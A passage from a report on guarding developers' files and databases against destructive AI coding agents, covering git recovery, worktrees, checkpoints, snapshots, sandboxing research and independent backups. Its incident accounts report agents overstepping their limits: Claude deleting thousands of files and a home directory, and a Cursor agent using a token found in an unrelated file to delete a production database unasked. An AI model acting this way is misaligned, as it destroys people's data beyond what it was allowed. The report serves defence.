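The script also damaged the project's `.git` folder. The index survived, so git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. Some junctions may have led to subfolders such as `.git\objects`, which would explain why the index, a file directly inside `.git`, survived. The developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote.

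Other Reddit users suggested file-recovery programs and Windows shadow copies, automatic snapshots of a disk. Neither Antipov nor InternetUA reports that the developer recovered anything, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable.

Claude was probably trying to follow the instruction to leave the originals alone, since it was deleting a folder that everyone thought of as a copy. A worktree or clone of real files would have been safe to delete this way. A sandbox that allowed writes only inside the mirror should have blocked the deletion, because the operating system checks where a file really is. However, Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows outside WSL2.

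macOS and Linux have symbolic links, which can cause the same problem. When `rm -rf` finds one inside a folder, it deletes the link and leaves the target alone, but a script that an agent has just written may not be so careful. Before letting an agent delete a copy, a developer can list the links in it with `find . -type l` on macOS or Linux, or `dir /al /s` in the Windows command prompt.

### Common problems with worktrees

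A new worktree contains only the files that git tracks, so the project may fail to start because `.env` or another ignored file is missing. Claude Code can copy such files if the developer lists them in `.worktreeinclude`. Cline, another coding agent, also supports `.worktreeinclude` and copies only the listed files that git ignores. Copying `.env` gives the agent any passwords and database addresses in it, so it's safer to give each worktree its own test database and keep production credentials out of the copied files.

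Each worktree or clone also needs its own dependencies, the outside packages a project uses. If one copy takes up 1 GB, five agents need 5 GB, twice as much as the working files in the earlier example. Cline's documentation suggests copying `node_modules`, the folder where JavaScript projects keep their packages. This saves installation time but not disk space.

Linking every worktree to a single `node_modules` folder is risky because a package manager that empties the folder before reinstalling could empty it for all of them. On a Mac, `cp -cR` is a better option because it makes separate copies that share disk space until one of them changes.

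Separate worktrees can also conflict over ports, which a tutorial from OCDevel lists among the collisions that developers will actually run into. A port is a number that identifies a network service on a computer, and two programs can't normally use the same one. If Sam's test website already uses port 3000, an agent that tries to start its own copy there will get an error. It might then stop Sam's server to free the port, or test Sam's website by mistake and report that its own change works. Setting a different port for each worktree prevents this.

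Worktrees can also stop working inside containers. By default, the pointer file contains a full path such as `/Users/sam/shop/.git/worktrees/shop-agent1`. If Sam mounts only the worktree at `/workspace` in a dev container, that path doesn't exist in the container and git commands fail. The `--relative-paths` option makes git write a path relative to the worktree instead, but the container must still have the main repository in the same relative position. Mounting the whole parent folder achieves this, but it also lets the agent delete everything in that folder. Older versions of git can't open a repository that uses relative paths.

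Running `git worktree repair` in the container may fix the worktree's paths there but break them on the host. `git worktree prune` is riskier because it removes git's records of any worktree it can't find. If the container has the main repository but not the other worktrees, the command treats them as deleted. Their files remain on the host, but git no longer recognises the folders as worktrees. Developers can prevent this by running `git worktree lock` on each one beforehand, or avoid both problems by giving the container a clone.

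## Frequent commits and snapshots

Recoverability is how much data a developer can restore after a destructive command has run. A git commit limits the loss but, unlike isolation, doesn't keep the command away from the data. Recoverability matters most inside the project folder, because the agent has to be able to change files there.

Git can undo some accidents weeks later and others not at all, and the commands themselves give little hint of which is which.

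### How git keeps old versions

When someone commits, git saves the contents of each changed file as an object in the `.git` folder. The object's name is a hash, a long number computed from the contents, so a new version gets a new name and doesn't overwrite the old one. The commit is also an object, which records the project's files, the objects that hold their contents, and the previous commit. A branch stores only the name of its latest commit.

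If an agent runs `git reset --hard` to go back two commits, Git changes the branch record and the working files, but the two newer commits are still in `.git`. `git log` doesn't show them because no branch leads to them any more. They still appear in the reflog, a local list of the commits that HEAD has pointed to.

Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* gives an example in which a reset removes two of a repository's five commits from the output of `git log`, but `git reflog` still lists them. Running `git branch recover-branch ab1afef` creates a branch at the newer one, which recovers both because each commit points to the one before it. If an agent has also deleted `.git/logs`, where the reflog is stored, `git fsck` can search the object store for commits that nothing points to.

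Git eventually deletes abandoned objects in an occasional clean-up called garbage collection. Its manual page gives the default limits. A reflog entry lasts 90 days, or 30 if its commit is no longer part of the branch, and the commit is safe for as long as the entry exists. Objects that no branch, reflog or other record refers to are safe until they are two weeks old. The automatic clean-up starts only when a repository has about 6,700 loose objects or more than 50 packs of objects, so a small project may keep lost work for much longer.

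An agent can also end these periods early. `git gc --prune=now` removes unreferenced objects of any age, including the abandoned commits if the agent clears the reflog first. Developers use this combination to shrink a repository, so an agent asked to free disk space might well try it. Sam, the developer from the worktree examples, could extend the periods indefinitely by setting `gc.reflogExpireUnreachable` and `gc.pruneExpire` to `never`, but this uses some disk space and doesn't help if the agent deletes `.git`.

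### One morning's work

Suppose Sam and an agent are working in the same folder, `/Users/sam/shop`, on the `main` branch.

| Time | What happens | Where the work is stored |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 9:00 | Sam pushes `main` | `.git` and the remote |
| 9:30 | A colleague pushes a commit, which Sam hasn't fetched | The remote and the colleague's clone |
| 10:00 | Sam commits a discount feature | `.git` |
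| 10:20 | Sam edits `cart.js` and stages the edit with `git add` | The working file and `.git` |
| 10:40 | Sam edits `prices.js` without staging the edit | The working file |

The folder also contains `refunds.js`, a new file that Sam has never added to git, and `.env`, a settings file that git ignores. At 10:45 the agent does one of the following. Each row starts from this state.

| Command | What disappears | What Sam can get back | What git can't restore |
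| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| `git reset --hard origin/main` | The 10:00 commit and both later edits | The commit, from the reflog; the 10:20 edit, with `git fsck` | The 10:40 edit |
| `git clean -f` | `refunds.js` | Nothing | `refunds.js` |
| `git clean -fx` | `refunds.js` and `.env` | Nothing | Both files |
| `git stash`, then `git stash drop` | Both edits | Both edits, with `git fsck` | Nothing |
| `rm -rf .git` | All local history | History up to 9:30, from the remote | The 10:00 commit |
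| `git push --force` | The colleague's commit on the remote | The commit, from the colleague's clone | Nothing, if that clone survives |

The hard reset moves Sam's branch and tracked files back to the 9:00 commit. Git saves the branch's previous position as `ORIG_HEAD` before a reset, so `git branch rescue ORIG_HEAD` recovers the 10:00 commit. If the agent has since run more resets or merges, `ORIG_HEAD` may have changed, and the reflog is more reliable.

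The 10:20 edit is recoverable because `git add` had already copied the contents of `cart.js` into the object store. A git guide from the publisher Packt explains that `git fsck` can find lost file contents as well as lost commits. With `--lost-found`, it writes the contents to files named by hash, so Sam may have to open several to find the right one. Git has no copy of the 10:40 edit, which existed only in the working file. Sam's editor might have one, since some editors keep a history of saved files.

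The reset normally leaves untracked files alone, although it may overwrite one that is in the way of a tracked file. If Sam had staged `refunds.js`, the reset would have deleted it, because git would have treated it as a tracked file missing from the 9:00 commit. But staging would also have saved its contents in the object store, so Sam could have recovered them.

`git clean -f` deletes files that git never stored, so neither the reflog nor `git fsck` can recover them. The command requires `-f` by default, but an agent can add the flag itself.

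Adding `-x` to `git clean` makes it delete ignored files too. An agent might reasonably use this to remove build products and test a build from scratch, as Git's manual suggests. But it also deletes an ignored `.env` file, which may be the only copy of the developer's settings. Running the same command with `-n` first lists the files it would delete without deleting them.

Work in a dropped stash can often be recovered. An agent might stash Sam's edits to check whether a test passes without them, then drop the stash, assuming nobody needs it. Git stores a stash as a commit, so both edits are still in the object store, including the 10:40 edit that a hard reset would have destroyed. A plain stash leaves `refunds.js` and `.env` in place. The `-u` option also stashes untracked files, and `-a` stashes both untracked and ignored files.

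The stash no longer appears in any reflog once the agent drops it. Git's manual gives a longer `git fsck` command for finding dropped stashes, but the command searches for "WIP", git's default label. If the agent gave the stash a different name, the search can miss it, so Sam should leave out `--grep=WIP`. `git stash drop` also prints the hash of the stash it removes. If that output is still in the agent's session log, Sam can restore the edits without searching by running `git stash apply` followed by the hash.

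**Deleting `.git`** leaves every working file as it was at 10:45, including Sam's edits. Sam loses the reflog, any stashes, and the ability to return to the 10:00 version. To repair the repository, Sam can clone the remote into a new folder and move the clone's `.git` into the original folder. The clone includes the colleague's 9:30 commit, but Sam's files don't, so git would show the colleague's changes as undone. Running `git reset` with the hash of the 9:00 commit, without `--hard`, fixes this and leaves the files unchanged.

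**The forced push** leaves Sam's working files unchanged but removes the colleague's commit from the remote branch. An ordinary push would fail because Sam's branch lacks that commit, but `--force` replaces the remote branch with Sam's version. Sam's reflog can't recover the commit because Sam never fetched it. If the agent had used `--force-with-lease`, git would have rejected the push, because it checks whether the remote branch has moved since Sam last fetched it.

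After any of these losses, Sam should stop the agent and copy the whole project folder, including `.git`, before trying to recover anything, because a failed repair can destroy what is left.

### Committing before each task

Sam could have avoided most of these losses by committing and pushing just before giving the agent its task:

```bash
git switch -c sam/discounts          # start a separate branch
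git add -A                           # include new files
git commit -m "Before agent task"
git push -u origin sam/discounts
```

Running this at 10:45 would have saved everything except `.env`. The `git add -A` line is needed because the common shortcut `git commit -a` includes only files that git already tracks, so it would have left out `refunds.js`. If Sam commits again after each successful task, a bad reset can destroy at most one task's work. Pushed commits survive if `.git` is deleted, and the separate branch lets Sam push even though the colleague has changed `main`.

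The first drawback of frequent commits is a cluttered history. A day with an agent might produce thirty commits called "Before agent task", and a colleague can't tell from that name what changed. A developer can combine the last five commits into one without changing the working files by running `git reset --soft HEAD~5` and then `git commit`, as described in Git's manual.

This tidying conflicts with frequent pushing. If Sam has already pushed the five commits, replacing them on the remote requires a forced push, which Sam doesn't want the agent to use on shared work. Services such as GitHub let a project's owner protect chosen branches, so that the server rejects forced pushes and deletions there. This protection works whatever commands the agent runs, as long as the agent's credential can't change the rule. Sam's team can protect `main` and leave personal branches unprotected. GitHub can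 also combine a branch's commits when merging, so Sam can tidy them without a forced push.

Some of these commits will contain half-finished code. This is harmless on a personal branch, but on `main` a colleague may build from it or a server may deploy it automatically. It also makes it harder to find which commit introduced a bug. Combining the commits before merging also solves these problems. If a project's pre-commit checks reject the unfinished code, Sam can skip them by adding `--no-verify` to the backup commit command.

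For a quick snapshot that doesn't touch the branch at all, Sam can use two git commands meant for scripts:

```bash
git stash store -m "before agent" $(git stash create)
```

This records the current edits as a stash but leaves them in the working files. It omits untracked files, so it would have saved the edits to `cart.js` and `prices.js` but not `refunds.js`.

The most serious risk is that commits can include secrets. `git add -A` stages every new file that git isn't set to ignore, and one of them may be a key that the agent downloaded or a settings file with an unusual name. Deleting the file in the next commit leaves the secret in the repository's history. Git's recovery guide gives the example of a 5 MB file that someone adds by mistake and removes immediately afterwards. The repository stays almost 5 MB in size, and everyone who clones it gets the file.

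If Sam notices before pushing, rewriting the last commit keeps the password off the remote. After a push, it's safer to assume someone has copied the password and to replace it. Running `git status` before `git add -A` takes a few seconds and shows which new files the commit would include. Developers should still commit frequently, but they should check `.gitignore` before they start, and they need another way to copy the files listed there.

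### Checkpoints in agent tools

Several harnesses save their own copies of files, called checkpoints. Claude Code creates one for every user prompt. Typing `/rewind` or pressing Escape twice opens a menu for restoring the files, the conversation or both to an earlier checkpoint. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and normally deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

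Checkpoints don't capture changes made by shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code records only the edits made with its own file tools. `/rewind` can restore `cart.js` if Claude rewrote it with its editing tool, but not if Claude deleted it by running `rm cart.js`. Claude Code's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes the same limit for agents that developers build with Anthropic's tools. CodeBuddy Code is a rival product, and its *Checkpointing (Beta)* lists `rm` and `mv` among the commands it doesn't track.

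Nearly all the disasters in this report came from shell commands, so checkpoints would have done little for the developers affected. They are more useful against bad edits, as long as the agent doesn't make those edits through the shell too.

There are smaller gaps as well:

- Claude Code usually doesn't restore edits made by subagents, the helper agents that Claude starts for parts of a task.
- It normally misses edits that the developer makes by hand or that another session makes at the same time.
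- It skips symbolic links and hard-linked files. The package manager pnpm hard-links many of the files it installs, so these keep their current contents after a rewind.

Options to restore code appear in the menu only if Claude Code has captured file edits since the chosen prompt. Someone who opens the menu after a destructive shell command may therefore be able to restore only the conversation. Anthropic tells users to keep using git for permanent history.

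### File-system snapshots

A file-system snapshot covers what git and checkpoints leave out. It saves the state of a whole disk, or a chosen part of it, including ignored files and the `.git` folder. File systems such as ZFS and Btrfs can take a snapshot almost instantly because they don't copy the existing data. They write new data elsewhere on the disk and keep the old blocks for as long as a snapshot uses them, so the snapshot takes up extra space only as files change.

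If Sam's project had been on such a file system, with a snapshot from 10:44, Sam could have undone any of the local losses in the table. A snapshot covering the home directory would also have preserved it in the December 2025 case. On ZFS, deleting a snapshot normally takes administrator rights or special permission, so a mistaken `rm -rf` from an ordinary account leaves it intact. An agent that can use `sudo` without a password can delete snapshots too.

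Zhong and colleagues object that these snapshots fit agents poorly because they combine the agent's changes with everyone else's. Rolling back a whole file system to undo one bad command may discard an hour of the developer's own work. Developers also have to choose the folders in advance and move existing data to a new type of file system. Sam can usually avoid the first problem by copying only the missing files out of a snapshot. Moving the data is a bigger obstacle, especially on a work laptop.

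Apple's file system supports snapshots, and Mac users can take one by hand with `tmutil localsnapshot`. For a virtual machine, the hypervisor can also save the guest's entire virtual disk, including any test database on it, and an agent in the guest has no ordinary way to delete that copy.

All of these methods require a snapshot taken before the damage. A developer who takes one every morning can still lose a day's work, so researchers have tried taking one before every command.

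### Rolling back failed commands

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, December 2025) borrows the transaction from databases, where a group of changes either succeeds completely or leaves no trace. The prototype runs commands on a safe list, such as `git status`, and blocks those on a forbidden list, such as `rm -rf /`. For any other command, it copies the project folder, runs the command, and checks the exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded. If the code indicates an error, the prototype restores the copy; otherwise, it deletes the copy.

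In tests, Yan's prototype restored the project after all 20 induced failures and blocked all 20 forbidden commands. Copying the files increased the time to install a Python package from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds in a project of about 250 MB. Yan describes the extra 1.82 seconds as an overhead of 14.5%, but it is about 39% of the original time. If copying time grows in proportion to project size, a 2.5 GB project would add about 18 seconds to each such command. The prototype's disk used ZFS, whose snapshots would probably have been much faster, but Yan copied the files so that the method would also work on disks without ZFS.

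The exit code is a poor guide to whether a command did harm. `git reset --hard origin/main` reports success after destroying Sam's 10:40 edit, and `rm -rf` reports success even when it deletes the wrong folder. In both cases the prototype would discard the only good copy unless the command was on the forbidden list, which has the same gaps as any other filter. The prototype can also undo useful work. If an agent edits a file and runs the tests in a single command, one failing test makes the command return an error, and the prototype reverts the edit.

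The 100% figures therefore show that copying and restoring worked in the prototype, but not how often it would save a developer's files. Yan used ten prepared scenarios and a very small language model of about 26 million parameters. The failures included syntax errors and similar problems that the command itself reports, whereas most of the accidents in this report involved commands that worked exactly as written.

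### Holding changes until the user accepts them

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, holds back every change the agent makes to the real files until the user accepts the result, whatever the command's exit code. The agent sees its own changes as if they had already happened, so it can delete a file, build the project and run the tests as usual.

It does this in three steps:

1. **Staging.** The agent's commands run on top of YoloFS, which stores new and changed contents separately from the real files. It keeps a map from each path to its current contents, which may be a stored version, an original file or nothing at all. Deleting a file only marks its path as empty in the map.
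2. **Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS records a snapshot and shows the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, which the researchers call travelling. The abandoned changes stay on record in case going back was itself a mistake.
3. **Review.** At the end of the session, the user looks at the remaining changes and runs `yolo commit` to apply them or `yolo abort` to discard them. The agent can't do either, because YoloFS rejects such requests from the agent's side.

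This commit is separate from a git commit and also covers untracked and ignored files. With YoloFS, the agent's hard reset at 10:45 would not have changed Sam's real `prices.js`. The agent could have gone back one snapshot, or Sam could have aborted the session, though aborting would also have discarded anything useful the agent had done.

Undoing changes can't reverse the leak of a secret, so YoloFS also prompts the user for permission before the agent accesses certain places, including the home directory by default. The prompt shows the file and the operation the program requested instead of a long shell command.

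#### Eleven tasks with hidden damage

To test whether agents would notice harm, the researchers built 11 small projects in which a routine command also did something destructive. For example, a code formatter deleted the documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. The destructive code was visible in a short script in three projects, while in the others it was behind a chain of scripts or inside a compiled program that the agent couldn't easily read.

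Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it disassembled the compiled program, saw what it would do and asked the user. Codex asked the user in all 11, but only because its sandbox had blocked the command, and Codex didn't mention the hidden damage. Copilot asked in one task and let the damage happen in 10. Gemini CLI let the damage happen in nine and failed to run the command in the other two.

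With YoloFS, Claude Code detected and undid the damage in eight of the 11 tasks, although nobody had told it to check for damage. After the packaging command, it found that the source folder, the README and the licence were missing, and it restored the previous snapshot before reading the scripts to find out why.

In the remaining three tasks, Claude accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the job. One script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, which Claude took to be a normal part of deployment. The other two reset configuration files. YoloFS still protected the real files by holding these changes back, so a user could have rejected them.

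The experiment didn't test whether a user would. A final review is still an approval prompt that people may accept carelessly, even if it's more informative and appears less often. A list showing that `src/` has disappeared is easier to judge than a shell script, but real lists can be very long. In a separate speed test that built the Linux kernel, the final step applied changes to more than 100,000 files.

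Eleven tasks are also too few to establish a success rate. The researchers designed the tasks, but even in a random sample of real accidents, eight successes out of 11 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 90%. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made it easier for every agent to inspect the code beforehand but also made a missing folder stand out afterwards. The tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models might catch more of the damage with or without YoloFS.

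#### Routine work

The researchers also tested whether YoloFS would get in the way. They gave each agent 112 tasks, each a single file operation such as copying or deleting a file, either inside or outside the project. The test program always selected "don't ask again" when that option was available.

| Harness | Tasks completed | Questions to the user per task |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
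| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

Across all the tasks, YoloFS cut Claude Code's questions from roughly 100 to 45. The average fell from 0.8 questions per task to none for work inside the project, but only from 1.1 to 0.9 for work outside it. Codex did equally well with an ordinary sandbox that lets the agent write to the project freely, so developers don't need a new file system just to get fewer questions. YoloFS's advantage is that the developer can still undo what happens inside the project.

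Tests of single file operations are weak evidence of how a file system will handle a two-hour session in which the agent installs packages and starts servers. The speed results are more convincing because they come from a realistic job, a sequence of kernel edits and builds. YoloFS was about as fast on this job as the ordinary Linux file system, apart from 3.5 seconds at the final commit, while OverlayFS, the layered file system that containers use, was 18% slower than YoloFS. OverlayFS also failed after about 50 snapshots, whereas YoloFS handled hundreds without slowing down.

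YoloFS is free to download, but it runs only on Linux, so it wouldn't have been available to the Mac users who lost their home directories. It also controls only files, so `yolo abort` can't undo a deletion in a database on another server.

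## Backups kept off the machine

Commits, checkpoints and local snapshots are usually on the same disk as the files they protect, so an agent with enough access can delete them too. A true backup must be independent of the original, meaning that no single command, account or key can destroy both. *Achieving Resilience* (Wunder, Wash and colleagues, 2025), a survey about data loss on personal devices, also includes independence in its definition of a backup.

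An agent that holds a key with permission to delete a backup can do so even if the backup is in a data centre 5,000 km away. An unplugged USB drive in a developer's desk is out of the agent's reach, although a fire could destroy both the drive and the laptop.

### Copies that aren't independent

Many developers already have a second copy of their work somewhere, but it often protects against a different kind of accident.

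| Copy | What it survives | What can still destroy it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Synchronised folder | A broken or stolen laptop | Deleting the files on any connected device |
| Database replica | A broken server | Deleting the data in the original database |
| Local snapshot | `rm` from an ordinary account | An administrator's command, or a failed disk |
| Hosted repository | `rm -rf` on the laptop | A forced push or a deletion with the agent's key |

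A synchronised folder, such as one in Dropbox or OneDrive, soon copies any deletion to every connected device. According to VPNOverview's *Ransomware Attackers Compromise Backups to Ensure Ransom Payment*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against relying on these services alone because they also synchronise files that ransomware has encrypted.

Many of these services keep deleted files for a few weeks, and the Davidov family recovered their photos from iCloud after Claude Cowork deleted them. But in a talk reported by Smith (2026) in *HYCU Found 30+ Ways to Destroy a Git Repo*, Amarnath Rampratap of HYCU, a company that sells backups, pointed out that a recycle bin doesn't catch overwritten files and that some deletions made through a service's API skip the bin. An agent changing 50 records a minute would make 72,000 changes a day, which could fill the bin before anyone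 looked.

A replica is a live copy of a database that repeats every change made to the original. It can take over if a server breaks, but if an agent deletes a table, the replica deletes it moments later. Replicas held by one provider can also disappear together. When Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian retirement fund, storing the data in two regions did not protect it. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra*, UniSuper recovered only because it had a backup with another provider.

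A hosted repository on a service like GitHub is the most useful of the four for programmers, but it holds only what someone has pushed. GitHub also keeps deleted repositories for 90 days. HYCU's *GitHub Should Be the #1 Thing You Back Up* points out that the 90-day retention doesn't help after a forced push, which GitHub treats as a legitimate change.

### How often, how long and how many

If Sam's laptop makes a backup every hour, a deletion can destroy at most an hour's work. The average loss is half an hour, because the deletion is equally likely at any point between two backups. With nightly backups, the maximum is 24 hours and the average is 12. HYCU calls hourly backups the minimum for repositories that agents work on. Hourly backups may be excessive for someone who pushes after every task, but they're reasonable for a database that customers change all day.

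These figures apply only if a backup from before the deletion still exists when someone notices the loss. Suppose an agent deletes a folder at 6 p.m. on Friday and Sam notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. If the backup service keeps only the last 48 hourly copies, none of them contains the folder.

Keeping some older copies solves this without storing every hourly one forever. For example, the hosting company Railway offers daily backups kept for 6 days, weekly ones kept for 27 and monthly ones kept for 89, according to its *Backups*. If a customer uses all three and notices a loss after ten days, the daily copies from before the loss are gone, but there is still a weekly one made up to seven days before the loss.

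More copies help only if they fail independently. If Sam has three independent copies and each has a 5% chance of being unusable when needed, the chance that all three are unusable is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

The calculation no longer applies if one key can delete all three copies. If there is a 1% chance that an agent misuses that key, the chance of losing everything is at least 1%, or 80 times the calculated figure. Adding a fourth copy under the same key doesn't reduce this risk.

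Engineers met the same problem with RAID, which spreads data over several disks so that the data survives if one fails. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* cites earlier work showing that system crashes and other events that can affect several disks at once make RAID much less reliable than the original calculations predicted.

The "3-2-1" rule recommends keeping three copies of data on two devices, with one copy stored elsewhere. It's a good start, but it doesn't cover access keys, so a developer could follow it exactly and still have a token on the laptop that can be used to delete all three copies.

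### The PocketOS database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder described the incident about 30 hours later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account a few days later (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

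The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tests changes before customers see them. When some credentials didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage area where Railway keeps a database's files, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed a key for this and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other action on the account, including deleting production storage. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but Railway hadn't made the choice obvious.

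The agent then sent Railway a single web request with the token and the volume's ID. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

The volume contained the production database. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's later explanation isn't a reliable record of why it acted, but this one is consistent with the request the agent sent.

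The backups were deleted too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. Its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, but Crane objects that copies that disappear with the original aren't backups. The newest copy PocketOS could restore on its own was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

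Railway reports that PocketOS got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also describes the data as restored, apparently in full. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site, whether or not a customer has also set up backups, but it doesn't specify which set it used. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's request used an old route that deleted the backups' records along with the volume, so the backups looked unavailable in Railway's interface.

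Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. The restoration came about two days after the deletion. Railway's own copies saved PocketOS, but Crane had not arranged them and could not restore them without help.

Some retellings get basic facts wrong. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud, but Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, which only supplied the model.

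Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to volume deletions made this way, matching the delay it already applied to deletions through its website, and now delays deleting the backups as well. This would have let PocketOS undo the request. It wouldn't help a team that notices a deletion after the 48 hours have passed, such as one made on Friday evening and discovered on Monday morning.

The delay also doesn't seem to cover every way of destroying a volume's contents. In May, a customer asked for help on Railway's forum after accidentally replacing a production database's volume (muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*). The reply said a deleted volume had a 48-hour grace period but suggested that a wiped one did not.

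### Why solid-state disks rarely give files back

People who lose files without a backup often try recovery software, which has a fair chance of working on an older magnetic disk. When a program deletes a file on such a disk, the operating system removes the file's name and marks its space as free, but the contents stay until something overwrites them. Recovery software searches the free space for what is left.

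A solid-state disk works differently because its memory chips can't overwrite old data directly. The disk writes data in small units called pages, but it can erase only a large block of pages at a time. Managing this efficiently requires identifying the pages whose data is no longer needed, so the operating system sends the disk a command called TRIM, which lists the space that deleted files occupied.

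After a TRIM command, the disk usually discards its record of where that data was. If recovery software then tries to read the data, the disk typically returns zeros, even if it hasn't erased the chips yet. It erases them later, when it's idle or needs the space. Reading the chips directly in a laboratory is difficult and expensive, and it's usually useless if the disk was encrypted, as the internal disks of modern Macs are.

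macOS and Windows normally send TRIM soon after a deletion, whereas many Linux systems send it once a week. A Linux user who has just lost files may therefore have a few days to act before the next run. They should stop the agent, run `sudo systemctl stop fstrim.timer` to cancel the weekly TRIM, then shut the computer down and examine the disk from another one. Some external USB drives never receive TRIM, so recovery software is worth trying on those.

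Looking for other copies of lost files is often more productive than scanning the disk, and Sebastien Guillemot recovered much of his 700 GB home directory this way.

### HYCU's list of ways to lose a repository

HYCU's *30 Ways to Lose Your GitHub Data (and How to Avoid Them)* lists accidents that can damage a repository. By September 2026, the company counted more than 30. HYCU has an obvious interest in a long list, and some entries, such as inconsistent character encoding and files that still contain merge conflict markers, are not really ways to lose a repository.

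Other entries describe accidents that could easily happen during an agent's ordinary work:

- `git push --mirror` makes the remote match the local repository exactly. If the local copy is incomplete or the address is wrong, it can erase branches and tags that exist nowhere else.
- A script that runs automatically on the server can delete or overwrite code because of a mistake in its settings.
- A service like Dropbox can corrupt a repository by synchronising its files while git is changing them.
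- A shallow clone, which contains only recent history, is an incomplete copy that someone may mistake for a full one.

According to Smith, HYCU considers five patterns specific to agents. An agent may delete branches that only looked out of date, force-push after failing to reorganise commits, or rewrite the history of a dozen repositories at once. Someone may also steal an agent's token, or an automated job may run a destructive command that an agent wrote.

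A person could make most of these mistakes too, and Rampratap acknowledges that their mechanics are "almost all classic." He argues that agents differ in how fast and when they work, since they can go through many repositories at night when nobody is watching. The list doesn't include how often each accident happens, so it can't show which ones deserve the most attention.

### Setting up an independent backup

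A developer first has to decide who can delete the backups. They can open a separate account for backups, ideally with a different provider, and keep its password off the machine where the agent works. They then give the backup program a key that can add new copies but not remove old ones, so an agent that finds the key can upload junk but can't delete earlier backups.

Alternatively, a second computer can log in to the agent's machine and copy the files. That machine then holds no key to the backup, and the second computer needs only permission to read the files.

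Keeping backups with a different provider also helps when the first one fails. Google Cloud once cut off Railway without warning, and Railway took eight hours to restore its services, according to The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again*. Even when an outage destroys no data, customers may want a copy they can reach until service returns.

The storage should also keep earlier versions of each file. Overwriting a file then adds a new version and deleting it hides the old ones, so the developer can restore them. But an account with enough permission can usually delete the versions too. Undeletable storage blocks requests to delete or change a copy until a chosen date. NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* suggests blocking all such requests once a backup exists. The advice is meant for attacks, but it also protects against an agent that has a valid key and tries to delete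 backups by mistake.

Amazon's storage service has a feature called Object Lock, which can prevent a copy from being deleted until a set period ends. In its strictest mode, even the account's owner can't delete a locked copy early without closing the whole account. The owner has to keep paying to store a mistaken upload until the lock expires, so a few weeks is a sensible period to start with.

Good backups can still be lost if the service keeps a fixed number of copies. If it keeps the latest 30, a faulty script that makes 30 empty copies will replace all the good ones. Keeping each copy for a fixed time avoids this. *New guidance on ransomware-resistant backups*, a summary of the NCSC's principles, also recommends alerts for unusual changes, and a backup that suddenly shrinks by 90% should trigger one.

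The backup has to include the files that git leaves out. For a repository, Sam can put every branch, tag and commit into one dated file:

```bash
git bundle create ../shop-$(date +%F).bundle --all
```

Uploading the bundle each night preserves the repository's history even if someone later force-pushes. A mirror clone that updates every night is less safe because it copies the forced push. But the bundle doesn't contain uncommitted work, untracked files or ignored ones such as `.env`. An ordinary backup program that copies the whole project folder includes all of these. Since those copies will contain passwords, Sam should encrypt them and keep the encryption key somewhere other than the laptop.

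Copying the files of a running database can produce an unusable mixture of old and new data, so it's better to use the database's own export program, such as `pg_dump` for PostgreSQL. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* explains how to run `pg_dump` every night and upload the result. It describes these exports as the only backup layer that survives the deletion of a project or volume.

However, the guide's example creates the storage for the exports inside the same Railway project. A token with full access to that project might be able to delete the exports along with the original data, the same problem PocketOS had. The guide also allows storage outside Railway, which is the better choice.

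A database can keep a continuous log of its changes between exports. Railway uses this log to restore a database to any moment in roughly the last four weeks, including the minute before an agent deleted a table. Restoring from the log loses much less work than restoring from a nightly export, but the log is stored by Railway, so a developer still needs the exports.

It's also best not to have the agent run the backup. During a routine backup, Claude Opus 5 reportedly mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary copy and deleted it (Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*). An agent can help write the backup script, but a scheduled job that the agent can't edit should run it.

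### Test restores

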